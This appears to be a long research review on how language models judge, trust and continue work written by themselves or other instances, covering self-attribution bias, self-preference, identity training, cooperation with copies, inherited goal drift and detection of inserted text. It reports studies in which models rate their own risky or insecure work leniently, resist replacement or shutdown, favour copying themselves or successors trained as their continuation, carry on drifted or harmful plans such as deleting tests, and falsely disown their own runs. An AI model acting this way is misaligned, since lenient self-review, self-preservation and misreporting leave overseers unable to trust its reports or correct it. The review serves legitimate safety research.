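The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the work. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches just as well when they appeared in its own turn, ranking the working patch higher 99% of the time. When told they had written essays that they had not, seven of the ten models became harsher on average. Gemma 3 27B raised its harmfulness ratings by 2.4 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its ratings by 0.7. Computer tasks were a partial exception, because ratings shifted noticeably even for risky actions the model had not generated.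 Testing a reviewer only on work it did not write can therefore miss most of the bias.

In the previous-turn format, the instance that rated the patch had not written it. The researchers recorded the patch in one run and inserted it into another as the model's own turn, which led a new instance to judge an earlier instance's work leniently. The format of a handover may therefore affect whether the next instance approves a plan. If software passes the plan along in a file or a user's message, the new instance sees it in roughly the same way as in the baseline condition. If the software restores the full conversation after a crash, the plan returns to the model's own turn, and the new instance is likely to judge it as leniently as its author would. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

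### Telling the model "you wrote this"

Simply telling a model that it wrote the work has a much weaker effect. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's turn and varied only what they told the model about authorship. They said that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

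Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such statements do matter, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. They then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every model chose from the same sentences, the selections could not contain a model's own prose style. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely.

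The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Neither the label's accuracy nor who had actually made the selection had a detectable effect. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with its ratings of unlabelled work, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores under the "own" label and barely changed them under the "other" label. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores under the "other" label and didn't change them under the "own" label. Six of the ten models both raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

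These results conflict less than they appear to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. In a smaller follow-up with research proposals, which are closer to plans, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings. A statement of authorship probably shifts the verdict slightly and could change it in a close case. No one has shown it causing a reversal like the one Claude Opus 4 made when a document leak appeared in its own turn.

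### Preferring its own text and recognising it

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by others, and self-recognition is its ability to tell which text is its own. Tests for both compare different texts, whereas a test for self-attribution bias keeps the text the same and changes where it appears. A model can have one trait without the other. For example, it might prefer its own plans because of their style without being able to tell who wrote them.

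*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) suggests that a model's preference for its own writing is linked to its ability to recognise it. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries by the three models and by people. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. In some comparisons, they also swapped the names attached to the summaries. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference.

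Later studies disagree about how well models recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. One found no consistent ability, because the models picked whichever answer they thought best. In the other, some models did clearly better than chance. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a text. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. The models rarely claimed a text as their own, and when they had to name which of the ten had written it, they did little better than chance.

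A model may process its own text differently even if it can't identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated after it read a passage it had written than after it read one by another model. The effect was strongest when the model had both written and read the passage in its default assistant role. Such implicit recognition could help explain why self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own work, though nobody has shown that it does.

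Much of what looks like self-preference may be a taste that models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. All five liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin then calculated how much more often a model chose model-written text when it was the author:

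own-model premium = average choice rate for its own text − average choice rate for other models' text

The calculation covers every pairing of the five models as writer and judge, so a premium cannot come from a writer that every judge likes or a judge that likes all model-written text. The premium was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.14). The study would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. If newer models also share preferences, an instance would approve a plan by another developer's model for much the same reasons as a plan by its own model.

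### Is the model's own work simply better?

A strong model might favour its own answers because they are more often right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own. Much of the self-preference in strong models is therefore justified.

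When its own answer was wrong, the same model still preferred it to a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to prefer their wrong answers more often. These results seem to show bias, but they could also mean that a model that can't solve a problem can't judge solutions to it either.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that was merely confused should favour both equally. In the paper's rerun of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers 34%. Only this 20-point difference might be due to authorship, and it comes from just 20 problems.

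This control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment from 2024, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially among larger models answering factual questions, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

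Other comparisons that control for quality give mixed results. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images and preferred their own answers to other models'. On average, this preference was stronger among wrong answers than right ones, the opposite of what one would expect if models favoured their own work for its quality. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in their unlabelled ratings after accounting for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

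*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts, using corrections that a program had verified as good. Four mid-tier models accepted corrections to their own drafts 5.1 percentage points less often than a fresh model did, a gap that could be due to chance (95% interval from 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more). The study rules out only a large effect, so instances may still slightly resist corrections to their own plans.

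Researchers also disagree about whether a model judges more fairly when it reasons first. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced a model's preference for its own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent when they applied their control, and that Qwen models became more biased.

Better quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because the patch is identical in each format. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches also became less predictive of which patches worked, which is evidence against the view that an author rates its work higher because it knows more about it.

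## Does a model treat another instance as itself?

A model tends to judge work more leniently when the work appears to be its own, so its verdict on another instance's plan may depend partly on whether it regards that instance as itself. People rarely doubt what "I" refers to, but for a language model it could mean the weights, which many instances share, or only the process running now. It could also mean the family of models a developer has released over the years, the goal the model is working towards, or its stable preferences.

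Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, define each of these self-conceptions by what counts as the same self and when that self ends. Deleting every copy of a set of weights would end a self defined as those weights, but would only shrink a self defined as the whole model family. A self defined as a goal would be unaffected as long as some other system still pursued that goal.

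The definitions also suggest different attitudes to another instance's plans. Suppose one instance wrote the plan to delete failing tests, and another instance with the same weights but different instructions is reviewing it.

| "I" refers to | Is the plan's author "me"? | Likely attitude to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, whatever its instructions were | It is my plan, even if I wouldn't have written it here |
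| The running process | No | It is someone else's plan |
| The model family | Yes, and so are older and newer versions | It is my plan, as theirs would be |
| The goal | Only if it pursues the same goal | It is my plan if it serves the goal, whichever model wrote it |
| The preferences | Only if it has the same preferences | If the plan violates them, the author probably isn't me |

The last column is an inference from the definitions, and Hao and Ho did not test it.

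### Training a model to identify with its weights

Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on each self-conception separately, which produced 25 variants. The training data for each conception were 1,200 short answers to questions about identity. The researchers filtered out any preference, intention or value judgement, so the answers described only what the model is. They then tested each variant in a series of scenarios, most of which they sampled at least 64 times.

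In the first scenario, the researchers asked the model whether a separately running deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences was itself or a different individual. In the second, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated model. In the third, someone proposed making an extra copy of a deployment, which would not improve the work. The table shows the percentage of yes responses, averaged over the five models.

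| Trained to identify with | Identical deployment is "me" | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 |
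| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 |

The first column mostly confirms that the training worked. The weights variants, for example, had learned that anything with the same weights is the same self wherever it runs, so they were only applying that rule when they called the identical deployment "me". The replacement results are more informative, because the training data never mentioned whether a model should accept replacement. Variants that identified with something a copy could preserve usually let the copy take over, while those that identified with the running process refused both replacements. The comparison with the original models is less certain, because the original gpt-oss-120b reached a decision in only 20 of 64 responses to each version of this scenario.

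There is weaker evidence that self-conceptions increase models' support for copying themselves in particular. Approval of self-copying roughly tripled among the first four variants, but approval of copying unrelated deployments rose too. The gap between the two grew only from 15 percentage points in the original models to 20 to 27 points in these variants. Much of the increase therefore reflects greater tolerance of copying in general.

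Hao and Ho also let the models configure a more capable successor. 96% of the time, the original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator, and 4% of the time they chose one trained as their own continuation. Variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 10% or 11% for those that identified with their weights or running process. When the models could adjust how much of each self-conception went into the successor's training data, all five kinds of variant favoured their own in 67% to 88% of responses.

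A final scenario tested whether the models wanted to pass on what they identified with or only the belief about identity. The family, goal and preference variants kept what they identified with in 94% to 98% of responses. But the original models kept their own preferences in 98% of responses to the same scenario, so the training can't explain this result.

The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. The scenarios test whether a model accepts a copy existing, taking over or multiplying, but none shows the model a plan that the copy has written. A weights variant might call another deployment "me", let it take over and still object to what it proposes.

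### Why cooperate with an exact copy?

An instance could also go along with another because it expects the other to reason as it does, even if it doesn't regard the other as itself. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one version, with your points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
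|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you one more point whatever your partner does, so the usual advice is to defect. Two players who follow it get 1 point each, although they could have had 2. But if your partner is an exact copy of you in exactly the same situation, and neither of you decides by chance, you will both make the same choice, so you get 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. This argument holds even if you don't care about the copy. The online essay *Can You Control the Past?* describes the case with a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself.

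Many decision theorists would still defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. They follow causal decision theory, which says an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and your choice can't cause a separate copy to do anything. Evidential decision theory also treats the choice as evidence, so by cooperating you learn that your copy cooperates too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent designed to play against a perfect copy of itself should not follow causal decision theory, because it would do worse.

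With a partner who is only similar, the evidential argument depends on how much your choice tells you about theirs. Let P(C|C) be the chance that your partner cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) the chance that they cooperate if you defect. Cooperating earns 2P(C|C) points on average and defecting earns 1 + 2P(C|D), so the gain from cooperating is

2 × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] − 1.

An exact copy makes the same choice as you, so cooperating scores one point more than defecting. With any other partner, cooperating scores higher on average only if your cooperating, rather than defecting, raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.5. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of a partner who makes the same choice as you 90% of the time. That partner's chance of cooperating is 0.9 if you cooperate and 0.1 if you defect, a difference of 0.8, so cooperating scores 1.8 points on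 average and defecting scores 1.2.

A high agreement rate is not enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If two instances each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other, they agree 90.5% of the time. But neither one's choice helps predict the other's, so cooperating loses a full point on average. When both cooperate equally often overall, the difference in the formula equals the correlation between their choices, which has to be above 0.5 in this game. This is the same kind of quantity as r, the correlation between verdicts in the first section.

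Instances of one model are rarely exact copies in the sense the argument requires, because their contexts usually differ and sampling adds randomness. Simple computer programs can check whether they are identical by reading each other's code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player could do better by switching to a different program. But the program would defect against a partner whose code differed by a single line. An instance of a language model usually can't inspect its partner and has to rely on the information in its context.

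### Telling a model that its partner is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to such information. They told each model to maximise its own points in the game above and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

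Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, they often treated the similarity percentage as the chance that the partner would copy their choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise decide independently. On that reading, cooperating gives a higher expected score than defecting when similarity is above 50%. In a few responses, they assumed that the partner would otherwise do the opposite, which would raise the threshold to 75%. When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable, so that two cooperators got 5 points each, the threshold on the first reading fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B began to cooperate at much lower similarities.

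GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. In one explanation at 100%, it reasoned that defecting is better whatever the partner does, and that a partner who reasons identically would see this too, so both would defect. As Kundu and colleagues note, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tend to favour evidential reasoning more, so Haiku's response may become less common.

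The models that did cooperate rarely mentioned the partner's welfare in their reasoning. They mostly tried to maximise their own points, so their cooperation isn't evidence that they regarded the partner as themselves. Cooperation also became less common in larger groups. In a three-player game, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time. If two partners each independently have a 50% chance of following your choice, both will follow it only 25% of the time.

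Models also accepted claims of similarity on poor grounds. When Kundu and colleagues told them which test a similarity score came from, they responded in much the same way whether the test covered moral dilemmas, personality or decision theory. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded even to scores said to come from comparing random coin tosses. In another experiment, the researchers compared five models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The answers differed so much that models shown the similarity scores almost always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. When the models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning, they gave higher scores and earned 1.62 points. A message that falsely claims to come from a like-minded agent could therefore persuade a model to cooperate when a proper comparison would not justify it.

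In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account that fits this result in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. In their model, an agent is uncertain about both its own decision procedure and its partner's. If it infers that the two are similar, its decision to cooperate becomes evidence that its partner will cooperate too. Neither account requires the agent to have a concept of itself.

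### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A model's name gives less precise information than a similarity score. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models, all now old, play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally. With two players, a player who contributed one point lost 0.2 points overall, and the other player gained 0.8.

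In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The effect on how much the models gave depended on their other instructions. When the prompts told both players to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o gave 3.0 points more per round when told it was playing itself, and Sonnet 4 gave 3.3 more. When the prompts told both to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less and Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 less.

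One possible explanation is that the models couldn't infer their partner's instructions from its name. A model instructed to be selfish might expect another copy to be more generous than itself, and a model instructed to be generous might expect another copy to be less generous. Long and Teplica themselves suspect that the models were responding to the partner's similar abilities, but they are unsure.

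The effect also varied with the setup. In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the partner's name every round. The increases for selfish players shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4. In a third study, four instances of the same model actually played each other. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies, the reverse of the first study, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Telling a model that its partner is a copy can change its behaviour, but the direction of the change was not consistent across these experiments.

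### Continuations and forks

Models could cooperate with a copy because they value its success or because they expect something in return. This question came up in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, when some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances for the group's benefit. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tried to separate the two motives. In its simulation, instances earn credits for work and pay 10 credits a round for computing. An instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model under test chooses between two packages of work that pay it and another instance different amounts. In the basic version, the other instance never learns what the model chose, so generosity can't earn a favour in return.

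Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone in the basic version. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own and let itself be shut down so that others could continue. Its generosity towards copies is therefore little evidence of whether it sees them as itself. It valued credits for its copies more than credits for other models only when Perrault and Wilder told it that it was in a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its average credits over many runs.

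GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective. It usually accepted its own shutdown if that gave 10,000 credits to an instance described as its "continuation", but almost never if the instance was described as a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise identical, and in both the other instance had the same weights and context as Sol. Sol was also willing to accept its continuation's shutdown in return for 100 credits for itself. It seemed to treat itself and its continuation as sharing one account, with either instance dispensable, much as Hao and Ho's variants accepted replacement by an identical deployment.

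This sensitivity to a single word seems to conflict with Cuhel and colleagues' finding that correlation matters and identity doesn't, but the tasks differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner's choice affects the model's own payoff, so predicting it is useful. In Perrault and Wilder's basic version, the other instance makes no choice about how to divide the work, so the model has nothing to predict and the label may have more influence. Perrault and Wilder also warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter what current models do, so Sol might respond differently to a more realistic situation.

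Most instances that exchange plans are neither continuations nor forks in this sense, because they share weights but have different histories. Sol valued credits for such an instance less than its own. It valued credits for another model as much as its own when that model had different weights but, according to the prompt, similar goals. If Sol treats plans as it treats credits, it would be more likely to approve a plan that appears to serve its goals than one whose only advantage is that it came from the same weights.

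## Does a model carry on with a plan already under way?

Instances often receive half-finished plans. A predecessor may have already bought stocks, changed files or deleted tests, and the new instance has to choose the next step. Usually nobody asks whether it approves, so if it thinks the plan is wrong, it has to raise the objection itself or change course, which may mean undoing earlier work.

What the new instance knows about the work depends on how it is handed over. Software may restore the full transcript, pass on notes in a file, or summarize a long history that no longer fits in the model's context window. Notes and summaries can hide a bad plan. If they record only that all the tests pass, the new instance doesn't know that tests were deleted and can't object. A transcript shows the deletions, but it also gives the new instance many examples of the assistant deleting tests.

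Such examples affect the next step because language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing documents, where the earlier text is usually the best guide to what follows. Later training teaches them to follow instructions, but the tendency to continue a pattern remains. If a transcript contains thirty purchases of low-emission stocks, another may be the most likely next step, even if the instructions are to maximise profit. The effect is probably stronger for text in the model's own turn, which is marked as the assistant's. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own turn.

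### A portfolio that has already drifted

The trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* shows how much an inherited transcript can matter. An agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio quarter by quarter. In the main test, its system prompt says that its only goal is to maximise profit and that it should ignore emissions. Meanwhile, it receives news and emails from stakeholders about environmental damage, and praise if it gives in. The researchers measured drift at each step as

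D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − B)/T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, B is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total. A portfolio entirely devoted to the goal scores 0, and one entirely opposed to it scores 1.

In the original test, each model began with no history and traded for 30 steps. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now old, showed almost no drift. This held for the Gemini and Claude models whether or not they reasoned before answering.

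The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. The system prompt still set profit as the goal, and the emails continued. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift and generally made it worse. In one run, Qwen3-235B praised a holding for reinforcing the fund's commitment to sustainability. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

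The original test couldn't predict this because it also gave each model a helpful history. A model that chose correctly at the first step had one good example in its context at the second, and 29 by the last. It could resist the final email by following its instructions or by continuing its own pattern. After the handover, a model had to break the existing pattern to follow its instructions, so its ability to stay on a good course didn't show that it could return to one after a predecessor had left it.

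Part of the measured drift comes from the inherited portfolio rather than from the new instance's choices. Suppose the previous instance put 30 equal budgets into the wrong stocks, and the new instance puts the next 10 into the right ones but sells nothing. Drift would still be 0.75 (30/40) at the end.

Several models behaved similarly in a two-phase version. The agent first had to reduce the fund's emissions below a threshold and then switch to maximising profit, without being told when. GPT-4o-mini traded through the first phase and for 10 more steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that the goal was now profit and bought profitable stocks, but they kept the old low-emission ones. After a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. A longer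 first phase leaves the new model with more examples of the old behaviour and more old stock to sell, and the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

The researchers counted unsold stock as drift because the system prompt explicitly told agents to reallocate earlier investments. When they removed that instruction from the main test, GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the goal, while most other models behaved much as before. An instance may therefore disagree with a plan and still leave its results in place because it isn't sure that undoing them is part of its job. In the software example, it might stop deleting tests without restoring the ones already gone.

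Most models also behaved differently from run to run after the main handover, so if two instances inherit the same project, one could correct the plan while the other continues it. Some of this variation comes from context, since the available stocks and the emails differed between the ten runs. But all ten runs began with the same GPT-4o-mini history, so they can't show how much the results depend on that history.

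### New instructions, old history

The researchers expected a model's own history to affect it more than another model's would, because earlier work suggested that models recognise and favour their own text. To test this, they had each model trade for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit. They then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and had the model trade for 10 more steps.

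| | After GPT-4o-mini's drifted run | After its own run, with the goal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Consistently returned to the goal | Switched to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Mostly switched |
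| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did not consistently return to the goal | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's bad example but not its own old one, so these results don't show that a model's own history has a stronger effect in general. The two tests also differ in length and in which goal is correct, so they don't isolate the effect of authorship.

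In one run, the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 noticed the new goal and said it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although its earlier trades had followed the instructions it had at the time. An instance sees only its current context, so it can't tell that someone has edited the system prompt. It may therefore reject an earlier instance's plan as a mistake when the plan was correct under the old instructions.

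Giving too little weight to the system prompt does not explain every model's failure. The researchers tested this explanation by adding a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B could put the system prompt above a user's order to do the opposite, yet it still followed a record of past trades over the system prompt. A developer who tests only whether a model obeys the right instruction would miss this weakness.

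Models recovered much better in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages about deaths and bad publicity encouraged it to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the instructed order. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, that the length of the simulation matters, or that the models' own values play a part. An agent can also reorder the whole queue in one step, whereas the trading agents had to sell old stocks. "Recovery" here means following the system prompt, so a model scored well by putting insured patients ahead of sicker uninsured ones.

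### Noticing foreign text and resisting it

An instance might abandon an inherited plan because it notices that it didn't write the history. Wang and colleagues tested this with the preference questions, such as tea or coffee, that had passed their filter of seven rephrasings. They inserted text arguing for one of the options in three ways:

- They inserted reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, which the model had to continue before answering.
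- They inserted roughly the first 25 words of the model's answer, again breaking off mid-sentence.
- They inserted a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

Some companies don't let outsiders insert text into a model's private reasoning. For those models, the researchers put the reasoning in the visible response, between markers that imitate a reasoning block, so the test only approximates tampering with private reasoning.

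The researchers measured resistance and detection. Resistance means that the model's final position differed from the one the inserted text supported, even if only by hedging. Detection means that the model correctly identified whether someone had inserted part of its earlier text. The researchers tested this with a follow-up question, which the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

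When the inserted reasoning opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases and had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts as its own. Guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.5 never flagged a genuine text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the inserted ones, since (35.2 + 100)/2 = 67.6.

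The study also reports that Opus 4.5 resisted without flagging the text in 25% of cases and flagged it without resisting in 11%. The other two cells in this table follow from the totals.

| Inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 | Resisted | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

Across all models, insertion methods and directions of argument, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), so a model that is good at spotting inserted text is not necessarily good at resisting it. But this correlation compares average rates, and detection and resistance can still be associated across individual responses. In the table, Opus 4.5 resisted in about 69% of the cases it flagged and 39% of those it didn't. This doesn't show that detection caused resistance, because the model was asked about authorship only after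 it had answered. If it had just contradicted the inserted reasoning, it had an extra reason to say the reasoning wasn't its own.

Opus 4.5's response depended on how the text was inserted. When the text was a half-finished answer, the model flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. When the text was a complete earlier reply, these figures were 4% and 28%. This is probably because a half-finished answer leaves little room to change direction, whereas a new question gives the model an opportunity to reconsider. If so, software that resumes an agent between turns, perhaps with a question about how to proceed, would make it easier for the new instance to abandon a bad plan.

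Wang and colleagues also examined what makes a model detect or resist foreign text. All the models resisted more often when the text opposed their preference than when it supported it, with odds 6.5 to 32.4 times as high. This result alone can't separate detection from resistance, because a model that recognised all inserted text as foreign and ignored it would show the same pattern. It would return to its usual answer each time, which would count as resistance only when the text argued for the other option.

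When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected the insertion much more often, but their resistance to it showed little consistent change. If they resisted mainly because they recognised foreign text, resistance should have risen too. On these questions, they seem mostly to return to their preference without working out who wrote the text.

Detection also depends a lot on how the researchers ask. With the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might insert text made them better at detecting and resisting it, but they also flagged more of their own text as inserted.

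Another instance of the same model usually writes in the same style and has similar preferences, so its history offers few of these cues. Wang and colleagues found that inserted text was harder to detect when it imitated examples of the model's own responses. Tests that use a different model's history, such as GPT-4o-mini's trades, may therefore overstate how easily a model would notice that a copy of itself wrote the plan. They may not overstate resistance as much, since it depends more on the position the text supports.

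### Disowning inherited misconduct

Developers also run misalignment-continuation tests, which place a model partway through a transcript where the assistant has already begun seriously harmful actions and measure whether the model continues them. Wang and colleagues ended such a test by asking the model whether it had written the earlier assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

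The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had actually behaved this badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. The 88% therefore can't be read as a detection rate far above the 35% for inserted reasoning. If Opus 4.5 never disowned its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy would be 94%. If it disowned 88% of its own misconduct too, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance at telling who wrote the messages. It might just deny anything that an assistant like itself shouldn't do. The 88% also isn't a refusal rate, because the researchers asked the question after the model had continued the transcript.

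Other results from the study show that such false denials can happen. On transcripts of software repair, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written them, and disowned most of its own successful runs. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim runs that had succeeded than runs that had failed, as if the question were about credit. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Removing the tags changed how often models attributed text to themselves, so part of their apparent skill came from a flaw in the software.

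Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from 2,772 items based on existing conversations, either leaving an assistant turn alone or replacing it with text from elsewhere. Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models. When asked how likely it was that someone had tampered with a turn, it would rate a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked models to continue, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

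In one of these rare cases, the assistant boasted about identity theft in the inserted turn. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said it wouldn't say things like the earlier responses. It was right that it hadn't written them, but it inferred this from their content, and the same reasoning would have led it to disown a bad response it had actually written.

### What developers report

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it will continue harmful behaviour already under way in a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 test sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model sets up a scenario and a judge model scores the response. One score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful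 turns written as if by the tested model. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less so than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

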